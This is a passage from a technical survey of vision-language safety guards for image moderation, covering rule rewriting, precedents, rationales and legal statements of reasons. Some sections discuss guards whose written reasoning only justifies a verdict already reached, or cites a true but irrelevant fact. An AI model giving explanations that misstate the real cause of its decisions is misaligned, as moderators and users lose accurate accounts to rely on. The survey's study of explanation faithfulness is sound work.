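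Their results seem to contradict Yang's on one point. Models did best with typical examples of each violation and much worse with the examples most similar to the post under review, probably because all of those similar examples were violations, while the safe posts came from a fixed set. A harmless joke would be shown with dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had flagged and none that it had allowed. Consistent with this explanation, the models flagged too much. Yang's precedents include allowed pictures as well as forbidden ones. An operator who builds a library should therefore also store allowed content that closely resembles violations.

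### Rules that are easier to check

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that rewrites the policy and breaks it into small questions for a general-purpose VLM. "MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model, here another name for a VLM. CLUE uses no examples or labeled pictures.

One of CLUE's 14 rules forbids pictures of people or animals with bloody injuries that "appear shocking" and seem likely to kill them soon. CLUE could apply this rule, for example, to a picture of a badly wounded dog and a picture of a man with a bleeding knee.

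1. **Rewrite the rule.** A language model rates how objective each rule is from 1 to 10 and revises any rule below 9. This one scored 7. The revised version, which scored 9, drops "shocking" and asks whether the severity of the injury indicates imminent death.
2. **Discard irrelevant rules.** CLIP measures how well each rule matches the picture. For the dog, it would probably discard the rule about kissing and keep the one about injuries.
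3. **Split the rule into preconditions.** A person or an animal is visible, the body has visible bloody injuries, and the injuries indicate imminent death. A picture breaks the rule only if it meets all three. The man's knee meets the first two but not the third. A language model splits each rule once, and the operator reuses the result for every picture.
4. **Ask about each precondition.** The VLM answers "Yes" or "No", and CLUE corrects the probabilities for bias.
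5. **Reason at length if the answer is unclear.** The VLM writes out its reasoning about that precondition and then summarizes its conclusion.

The second step discarded 67% of the rules and kept the violated rule 96.6% of the time. If CLIP discards a violated rule, the VLM never checks it.

#### Correcting the probabilities

The fourth step addresses a model's bias toward one answer regardless of the picture. For example, InternVL2-76B gave "Yes" a probability below one half for many pictures that showed fatal injuries, probably because such pictures were rare in its training data.

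CLUE first computes a score *s*, using ShieldGemma 2's formula with *T* = 1 and *α* = 0. It then asks the same question without the picture to get a baseline *s*₀, and compares the two:

- If *s* − *s*₀ < −0.3*s*₀, the precondition is not met.
- If *s* − *s*₀ > 0.8(1 − *s*₀), the precondition is met.

Suppose the baseline for "the injuries indicate imminent death" is 0.1. CLUE then treats any score below 0.07 as a "No" and any score above 0.82 as a "Yes". If the wounded dog scores 0.4, an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would pass the picture, but CLUE leaves the question undecided.

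The method next hides the central object, here the dog, and asks again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the precondition is met, since the evidence must have been in the hidden part. A score of 0.4 can't fall that far, so the VLM has to reason at length. The correction works mainly by preventing hasty "No" answers. It can add a "Yes" but can't overturn one from the first comparison, so it wouldn't stop a false alarm that the background had already caused.

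#### Results on the Objective Safety Bench

To test CLUE, Wang and colleagues built the Objective Safety Bench from generated pictures. About 700 of the pictures break one of the 14 rules, and about 700 come close without breaking any. The table compares CLUE with a single prompt that lists all 14 rules and asks for a "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, CLUE | Violations caught, one prompt | Violations caught, CLUE |
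|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.0% | 86.3% | 36.7% | 88.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.9% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-34B | 66.6% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| InternVL2-76B | 85.5% | 94.8% | 79.7% | 95.9% |

With CLUE, the two small models were slightly more accurate than the 76-billion-parameter model was with a single prompt. LlavaGuard's 34-billion-parameter version caught only about a quarter of the violations, whether it used its default prompt or a modified one.

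The benefit varies greatly between rules. On the injury rule, InternVL2-76B judged every picture correctly with the single prompt, while CLUE missed three of the 40 violations. CLUE's largest gain was on a rule against kissing with the teeth exposed, where accuracy rose from 54% to 97%, and accuracy on a rule against kneeling with an open mouth rose from 66% to 91%. Both rules depend on a small detail that a model would be unlikely to classify as harmful.

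For InternVL2-8B, the corrected probabilities mattered most. Removing them lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 66.6%, while removing the preconditions lowered it only to 82.7%. Some parts of a rule can still be hard to judge after it is split up. In *RuleSafe-VL*, the best model averaged a macro-F1 of only 69 at identifying which single rules a case triggers, and rules about injuries were difficult because they depend on severity.

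Wang's team tested two wordings of one rule. Accuracy was 74% when the rule forbade people in swimwear from spreading their legs "in a suggestive way" and 98% when it forbade an angle of more than 90 degrees. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since there is no settled standard for what counts as "suggestive". Still, there is good reason to expect precise wording to help. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labeling text under a written policy, points out that a vague ban on offensive content lets a model rely on its general associations. A rule with exact definitions forces it to read the policy.

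The benchmark favors CLUE because its pictures are based on the same 14 rules that CLUE applies, already in their objective form. It contains no real photographs, and a platform's policy may be harder to rewrite as objective rules.

CLUE is also too slow to check uploads on a large site. With InternVL2-8B, it took 22 seconds per picture on one A100, about 140 times as long as PolicyShiftGuard-7B. With InternVL2-76B, it took 102 seconds on four. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE to label training pictures for a smaller guard. Labeling 10,000 pictures with the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 62 hours on one A100, but the operator would again have to train a guard for each new policy.

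### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Operator's work | Labeled pictures | Computing time | Errors it mainly removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | A definition and about four descriptions | None | 0.77 seconds per picture (H100) | Not recognizing what a new category covers |
| Precedents | Labeling pictures, and relabeling them when the policy changes | 16 per category for Yang, 40,000 posts for *CaseLaw* | Under 0.15 seconds per query (A6000) | Applying the wrong rule, or common sense instead of the rule |
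| Sharper rules | Checking the rewritten rules and setting limits such as angles | None | 22 to 102 seconds per picture (A100s) | Overlooking details, and answering "No" too readily |

Nobody has run all three methods on the same test, so their scores can't be ranked. Only the *CaseLaw* experiment measured many posts before and after a policy change, and it used relabeled cases instead of a written policy.

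CLUE's rewriting step is a sensible place to start because it needs no labels and adds no time per picture. The cannabis shop could replace "not people consuming them" with a rule against anyone holding a lit joint or pipe, or putting one to their mouth. Any guard can use this rule without the slower steps. If the guard still makes mistakes, written examples take less work than precedents. Precedents become worthwhile when a site already has moderators whose decisions it can store, or when its standard is easier to show than to describe.

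### When the policy itself is the problem

None of these methods can resolve a question that the operator has left open. If two careful moderators disagree about whether the photograph of the smoker "promotes" cannabis under LlavaGuard's policy, neither verdict is an error, so a better guard would not settle the disagreement.

Majumdar's team encountered this problem on Bluesky. Two people labeling all the posts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. The team then asked two people to judge which model had made the better decision on posts where Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed, and kappa was only 0.27. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, the two people agreed on the better decision in 40% of cases. Gemma more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness and Qwen its exceptions, so the policy's text could support either decision. *The Gray Area* (2026) found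 a similar pattern on Reddit, where language models did worse on cases that human moderators had disputed.

Before attributing errors to the guard, an operator can have two people label the same 100 pictures separately and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on 15, the guard can match only one of them on each of those pictures, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 92.5%.

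The remedy depends on why moderators disagree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes earlier research that separated one reader's uncertainty from disagreement between readers. More context reduced the uncertainty, and discussion reduced the disagreement. The news site's moderators may only need to see the article, but two moderators who read "promote" differently need to discuss it. The operator should then write the outcome into the policy.

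A more precise rule isn't always better. The 90-degree rule would block a swimmer doing the splits before a race and allow a suggestive pose at 80 degrees. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that platforms leave some rules open on purpose, so that moderators can use judgment in situations nobody foresaw. Several verdicts may then be defensible, and a test that accepts only one will mark other reasonable answers wrong.

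Even a clear definition may not change what a model decides. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models and moderation systems on three slurs that members of the targeted groups also use with pride. Explicit definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Whether such a word expresses pride or hostility depends on who says it and to whom, and a definition can't supply that information.

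## Do rationales improve accuracy or only make verdicts easier to check?

Training a guard on written explanations can teach it more about a picture than the label alone would. A guard can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning can change the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict cannot affect it, but leaves a record for a moderator or the user who uploaded the picture.

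LlavaGuard generates its rationale after its rating. Each token a language model generates depends only on what comes before it, so the rationale can't affect the rating. Rationales could make LlavaGuard's ratings more accurate only through training.

### What explanations add to training

Helff and colleagues argue that rationales make the assessments more transparent and let the guard learn the correct reasoning behind them. Collecting explanations written by people would have taken too long, so the team generated what it calls guided rationales by steering Llava-34B, a larger general-purpose model, toward the right answer.

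For pictures under the default policy, Llava-34B received the policy and an answer template with the correct rating and category already filled in, and wrote only the rationale. For exempted categories, the full policy made Llava-34B's explanations inconsistent, so the team asked only for two sentences on how the picture relates to the category. It then added a fixed statement that the policy doesn't treat this category as a violation, so the picture is safe.

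Every exemption example in the training data therefore ends with the same words, apart from the name of the category. When LlavaGuard explains why an exemption makes a picture safe, the explanation may look like a close reading of the policy but mostly repeat a sentence from training. Guided rationales also show how readily a model can justify an answer it is given. Llava-34B would probably have written an equally fluent rationale for a wrong label.

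Google's team used the opposite order, having Gemini reason through smaller questions before it labeled each picture. Another language model then condensed that reasoning into a short rationale. According to *ShieldGemma 2*, a random half of the training examples ask the guard only for "Yes" or "No", and the other half ask for JSON with the label and the rationale. The team hoped the JSON examples would improve the guard's reasoning about safety. Any improvement would have to carry over to the plain "Yes" or "No", because the guard's score comes from the probabilities of those two words.

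Neither team tested whether the rationales improved accuracy. Helff's team compared LlavaGuard with its base model, which was trained on neither the rationales nor the labels. Google's only ablation removed the borderline pictures. A fair test would train the same model twice on the same pictures and labels, once with rationales and once without.

#### How much weight the explanation should get

Xu and colleagues come closer to such a test with SafeVision's weighted loss. The loss for each token is larger when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The team multiplies each token's loss by a weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights:

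weighted loss = sum of (weight × token loss) / sum of weights

Tokens for the verdict get a high weight and tokens for the explanation get a low one. In the earlier example of a 60-token answer, weighting the verdict and category tokens at 100 would give them 84% of the total weight and leave 16% for the explanation.

As the team raised the weight, accuracy rose and then fell for both sizes of SafeVision. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, with the model learning the verdict at the expense of the rest of the answer. This is indirect evidence that the explanations are useful in training. But at a very high weight, a few tokens drive almost every change to the model, so it may memorize the labels of its training pictures whether or not the explanations are useful.

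There is better evidence that plain descriptions help, since SafeGuard-VL improved greatly from training on captions without verdicts. But those captions don't refer to a policy or justify a decision. The result suggests that training on text can help a guard recognize what is in a picture, which is only part of a rationale's purpose.

### Reasoning before the verdict

SafeVision allows a simple comparison because the same trained guard can be prompted to return either a label alone or a label with an explanation. In the examples that Xu's team writes for new categories, the description and the reason come before the result. If the guard also writes its explanation before its verdict, the explanation could change the verdict.

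On average, rationales made no difference to accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 89.1% both with and without them across six test sets, each covering one kind of harmful picture, such as weapons or cigarettes. With rationales, it did 2.1 points better on weapons and 1.8 points worse on pornography. It also took nearly five times as long per picture, 0.31 seconds instead of 0.065.

These tests require little reasoning. The rules stay the same throughout, and a guard that can recognize a cigarette needs little further analysis to reach a verdict. Reasoning should help more when a picture contains several relevant details and the verdict depends on which rule is in force.

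#### Thinking about seven policies

Song and colleagues tested this case directly by training versions of PolicyShiftGuard that write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before the verdict and comparing them with versions that answer in a few tokens. The first stage of training used 3,000 examples with reasoning, matched to the 3,000 short-answer examples.

| Model and training | Answer | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | PSS, held-out policies | Average F1 |
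|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, first stage | Thinking | 73.5 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 61.5 |
| 3B, first stage | Short | 85.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 65.8 |
| 3B, both stages | Thinking | 73.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 61.1 |
| 3B, both stages | Short | 85.6 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| 7B, first stage | Thinking | 78.2 | 49.7 | 41.4 | 64.0 |
| 7B, first stage | Short | 87.8 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 72.9 |
| 7B, both stages | Thinking | 77.0 | 52.3 | 46.8 | 64.6 |
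| 7B, both stages | Short | 86.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 76.9 |

Short answers had the higher average F1 in all four comparisons, by between 4.3 and 12.3 points.

The first-stage results give a fairer comparison between thinking and short-answer models. In the second stage, the short-answer models trained on matched pairs with the pair loss, while the thinking models trained with RL. Average F1 rose by four points for the larger short-answer model and hardly changed for the thinking models. The second-stage gap of 12.3 points therefore reflects both thinking and the difference in training method, so for the larger model the first-stage gap of 8.9 points is a better estimate of the effect of thinking.

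The results for the smaller model were mixed. Its thinking version had a slightly higher F1 on held-out policies. The scores imply that, after the first stage, it caught about 38% of violations there, compared with 34% for the short-answer version, and raised a few more false alarms. But its PSS was ten points lower, meaning that it less often got both sides of a policy flip right.

It is surprising that reasoning lowers accuracy. One possible cause is that the verdict is only a small part of a long answer, so a loss that gives the verdict more weight would be worth trying on the thinking models. Another is that 3,000 examples may be too few to teach a model to reason reliably about seven policies, even if they are enough to teach it to write "true | 05". A mistake early in the reasoning can also lead to a wrong verdict that a direct answer would have avoided.

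#### Thinking without guard training

Reasoning helped Qwen3.5-35B, a general-purpose model with no guard training. When Song's team let it think before answering, its average accuracy rose from 60% to 67% and its average PSS from 18.6 to 29.8. On the held-out policies, PSS rose from 11.8 to 23.3. The time per picture also rose, from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds.

Even so, a PSS of 29.8 is only slightly better than random guessing. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored far higher without writing any reasoning, and it took a small fraction of the time.

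The result for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B is less clear. Thinking raised its PSS from 4.4 to 17.8 but lowered its F1 from 47 to 32. As with Qwen3.5-2B, the accuracy and F1 are inconsistent with every case having been scored, so the scores probably leave out unusable answers. The model may have reached a length limit while still reasoning in those cases.

The results for trained and untrained models are compatible. An untrained model has not been taught to match images to policies, so working through the rules in writing gives it a chance to identify the one that applies. PolicyShiftGuard was trained on thousands of examples of this task and may be able to do it without the intermediate text.

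#### SingGuard's fast and slow modes

SingGuard was built to give both kinds of answer. Its training data contains more than a million examples with reasoning, over 300 times as many as Song's team used. Its fast and slow modes use the same trained model, so differences between training runs don't affect the comparison. The table gives the accuracy *SingGuard* reports on the changed rules.

| Verdict under default rules | Correct verdict | Fast | Hybrid | Slow |
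|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 76.4% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 68.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Safe | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Average | | 72.0% | 73.8% | 74.2% |

Slow mode classified 44 more of the 2,000 examples correctly than fast mode. The gain was largest in the two groups where the operator's list reverses the default verdict, at 2.8 and 4.2 percentage points. Reasoning ought to matter in these groups because the guard's initial verdict is most likely to be wrong there.

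The third row also helps explain why SingGuard was no better than Qwen3-VL-8B at allowing content that would break only a rule missing from the policy. In fast mode it was almost six points worse, so training seems to have made its quick judgments less flexible in these cases. It made up most of that gap when it reasoned first.

Slow mode helped less under fixed rules. It raised average F1 on pictures from 90.6 to 91.2 but lowered F1 on chatbots' answers from 87.7 to 87.0.

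Hybrid mode got most of the benefit while averaging 0.67 seconds per input, compared with 7.28 for slow mode, so it can't have reasoned at length on more than about 9% of the inputs in the timing test. A site with 3.7 million pictures a day, as in the earlier Bluesky estimate, would need about 310 copies of the guard running constantly in slow mode, 29 in hybrid mode and 18 in fast mode.

The developers later used RL to correct a problem in which the guard's reasoning merely justified its opening word. Their training data probably contributed to this problem, because they accepted an example only if its reasoning agreed with its opening word. The guard was therefore trained on few or no examples in which careful checking overturned a first impression. Accuracy on changed rules rose from 70.9% after SFT to 74.2% in slow mode after RL, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of leaving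 out the opening word from that of the extra training.

#### Short reviews in JudiAct

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, present a guard called JudiAct that writes much less before it decides. It checks requests to a chatbot that can see images, and the chatbot's answers, against a list of rules. Instead of "safe" or "unsafe", it chooses one of four actions:

- allow the request or answer
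- warn, which permits help with a caution or a correction
- review, which asks for missing information first
- refuse

Before choosing an action, JudiAct writes three short items that state a fact from the input, state a condition on giving help, and connect the fact to a rule. Suppose a user sends a picture of a frayed lifting sling and asks how to lift a load with it. The items might be "The sling is visibly frayed", "Lifting must wait for a sound sling" and "The rule on physical hazards requires a warning". JudiAct writes the fact without seeing the rules, which should make them less likely to influence how it describes the picture. It then chooses an action using all three items and the original picture, request and rules.

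The second stage of training rewards items that help with the decision. The model writes two alternatives for one item, keeps the other two items fixed, and judges the case with each alternative. If the correct labels score 0.6 with the first alternative and 0.4 with the second, training makes the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. "Combined risk" means judging whether the picture and the request are dangerous together.

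| Training | Action on requests | Action on answers | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 43.8 | 42.5 | 6.0 |
| Correct actions only | 73.8 | 69.9 | Not applicable |
| Full first stage | 75.2 | 70.7 | 50.5 |
| Both stages, no reward for better items | 75.0 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| Both stages | 75.3 | 71.2 | 52.7 |

Training on the correct actions produced about 95% of the total improvement on both requests and answers. The rest of the training added only 1.5 points on requests and 1.3 on answers. The written items may not account for all of that gain, because the actions-only version also lacked other parts of the training, such as labels for separate kinds of risk.

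The last two rows differ only in the reward for better items, which added 0.3 points on requests, 0.8 on answers and 2.7 on combined risk. The team used a single random seed, so the first two differences could easily be chance. The third is more plausibly real, since judging combined risk depends most on bringing separate facts together.

JudiAct also responds well to changes in its rules. It scored 70.2 on a measure that combines diagnosis with getting both sides of a rule change right, compared with 17.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B. But Qwen3-VL-8B had no training for this task, so the gap reflects the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the written items.

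Short reviews are still slow for an image guard. JudiAct took a median of 4.5 seconds per case on one A800, a data-center chip similar to the A100. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, which writes longer explanations, took 4.9 seconds on the same inputs.

### Explanations as a record

A rationale that adds nothing to accuracy may still be worth having. A user whose photograph disappears wants to know why, and in the European Union the law often requires an answer. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that removes or restricts a user's content for being illegal or against its terms generally has to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include:

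- what the service did to the content, and for how long and where the restriction applies, if relevant
- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term of service at issue, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The explanation also has to be clear, and as specific as is reasonably possible.

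A verdict of "unsafe" alone provides almost none of this. A guard that also returns a category or the title of a rule gives the service part of the fourth item, but not the explanation that goes with it. For the photograph of the smoker, a rationale could add that the picture shows an adult smoking cannabis and that the children's app forbids cannabis, but the service would have to supply the rest.

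#### Do people accept the rationales?

Three colleagues of Helff's team, none of them safety specialists, each checked 105 of LlavaGuard's assessments. They accepted 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales. Since they rejected 19% of the rationales but only 12% of the ratings, they must have accepted the rating but rejected the rationale in at least 7% of cases. A service that copied these rationales into its statements of reasons would send a fair number of users a wrong explanation for a correct decision.

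The true share of faulty rationales may be higher, because the form made it easier to agree than to disagree. Reviewers who chose "correct" accepted all three parts at once and moved on to the next picture, while those who chose "incorrect" had three more menus to fill in.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of people to grade explanations from 0 to 10. SafeVision's explanations averaged 8.99, GPT-4o's own 8.04, InternVL2.5-26B's 7.21 and LlavaGuard-34B's 5.66. GPT-4o scored SafeVision's explanations above its own, but it had revised SafeVision's policy during the repeated cleaning, so SafeVision may have picked up wording that GPT-4o scores highly. The grades covered precision, conciseness and consistency with the image, so an explanation could do well on all three and still cite a rule that the operator had deleted.

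#### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the verdict. Neither the human reviewers nor GPT-4o could judge faithfulness, because they saw only the image and the guard's answer.

Suppose a guard has learned that pictures of people on sofas in dim rooms are usually unsafe, because many of its training pictures of drug use looked like that. It flags the photograph of the smoker and writes that the person is smoking cannabis. The explanation is true and cites the right rule, so a reviewer would accept it. Yet the guard might also have flagged the same person holding a pen. Reviewers would discover the fault only after harmless pictures of people on sofas began to be removed.

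The difference could also matter legally. The Digital Services Act requires a service to state the facts it relied on in making a decision, and a true fact that played no part in that decision may not qualify.

To test an explanation, an operator has to change the image or the policy and see whether the verdict changes too. If a guard flagged a photograph because it shows a joint, replacing the joint with a pen should change the verdict to "safe", and so should removing the policy's rule on cannabis. Neither test is conclusive, since the picture might break a second rule, or the image edit might leave visible traces that affect the guard.

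LlavaGuard's exemption test is a version of the second check. The guard was far more likely to pass a picture when the policy exempted the violated category, so the category influences the rating for most of these pictures. The test can't show whether the guard reacted to the joint or the room, because either would lead it to the same category.

When the reasoning comes before the verdict, an operator can also alter the reasoning. JudiAct's second training stage does this each time it swaps one item for another and compares the results. If the choice of item didn't change the correct labels' scores, this stage would have nothing to reward. The small gains in the ablation suggest that the items have some influence, though the picture, request and rules probably determine most decisions by themselves. The SingGuard team's trouble with the opening word shows that putting reasoning before the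 verdict doesn't guarantee that it will affect the verdict.

An unfaithful explanation can still help a moderator find mistakes. When QwenGuard flagged the revolver in a museum display, anyone who compared its rationale with the policy could have seen the error. But a fluent explanation may also persuade moderators to accept wrong verdicts. A site could measure this by showing one group of moderators only the verdicts and another group the verdicts with rationales, then counting how many planted errors each group catches.

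#### Records that are easier to verify

SingGuard's slow mode documents its verdict rule by rule, marking each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable and giving evidence for each decision. A moderator can check each decision separately and see whether the guard skipped a rule. However, the model that wrote the training examples was given detailed versions of the rules, with subclauses and exceptions, while SingGuard was often given only summaries or titles. SingGuard may therefore have learned to apply details that are missing from the operator's policy, so a moderator should check that each reason it cites appears in the policy.

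The checklist that Song's team used to label its training data is more transparent. Some of its questions cover possible exceptions, such as a medical or news context. If an operator made decisions by applying the policy to the checklist answers, the explanation would necessarily show how each verdict was reached. For example, the answer "recognizable face: yes" and a rule against recognizable faces would lead directly to the verdict "unsafe". A user could dispute the answer about the face, and a moderator could settle the dispute by looking at the picture.

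PolicyShiftGuard learned from the checklist's verdicts, but it doesn't go through the checklist itself and returns only a category number. An operator could run PolicyShiftGuard on every upload and the slower checklist on the pictures it flags. The final decision would then have to come from the checklist, because otherwise the checklist would only explain a verdict that PolicyShiftGuard had already reached.

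CLUE, which splits rules into preconditions, has a similar advantage but is not tied to a fixed checklist. The "Yes" and "No" answers to the preconditions determine the verdict, so a moderator can see which precondition the model got wrong, but not always why it gave that answer.

A marked region is often the quickest record to check. After choosing an action, JudiAct can draw boxes around the relevant parts of a picture and pick out the relevant words in a request. For the photograph of the smoker, a box around the joint would show a moderator the evidence. Like LlavaGuard's rationale, the box comes after the decision and can't have caused it, but an operator can test the box by blurring the marked area and running the guard again. With a guard as fast as PolicyShiftGuard, this would add about 0.16 seconds for each flagged picture.

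Bounding boxes don't suit rules that require an image to contain something. A bank that accepts only images of identity documents and bank cards would reject a picture of a mountain lake because it contains neither, but no part of the picture could be marked as the violation.
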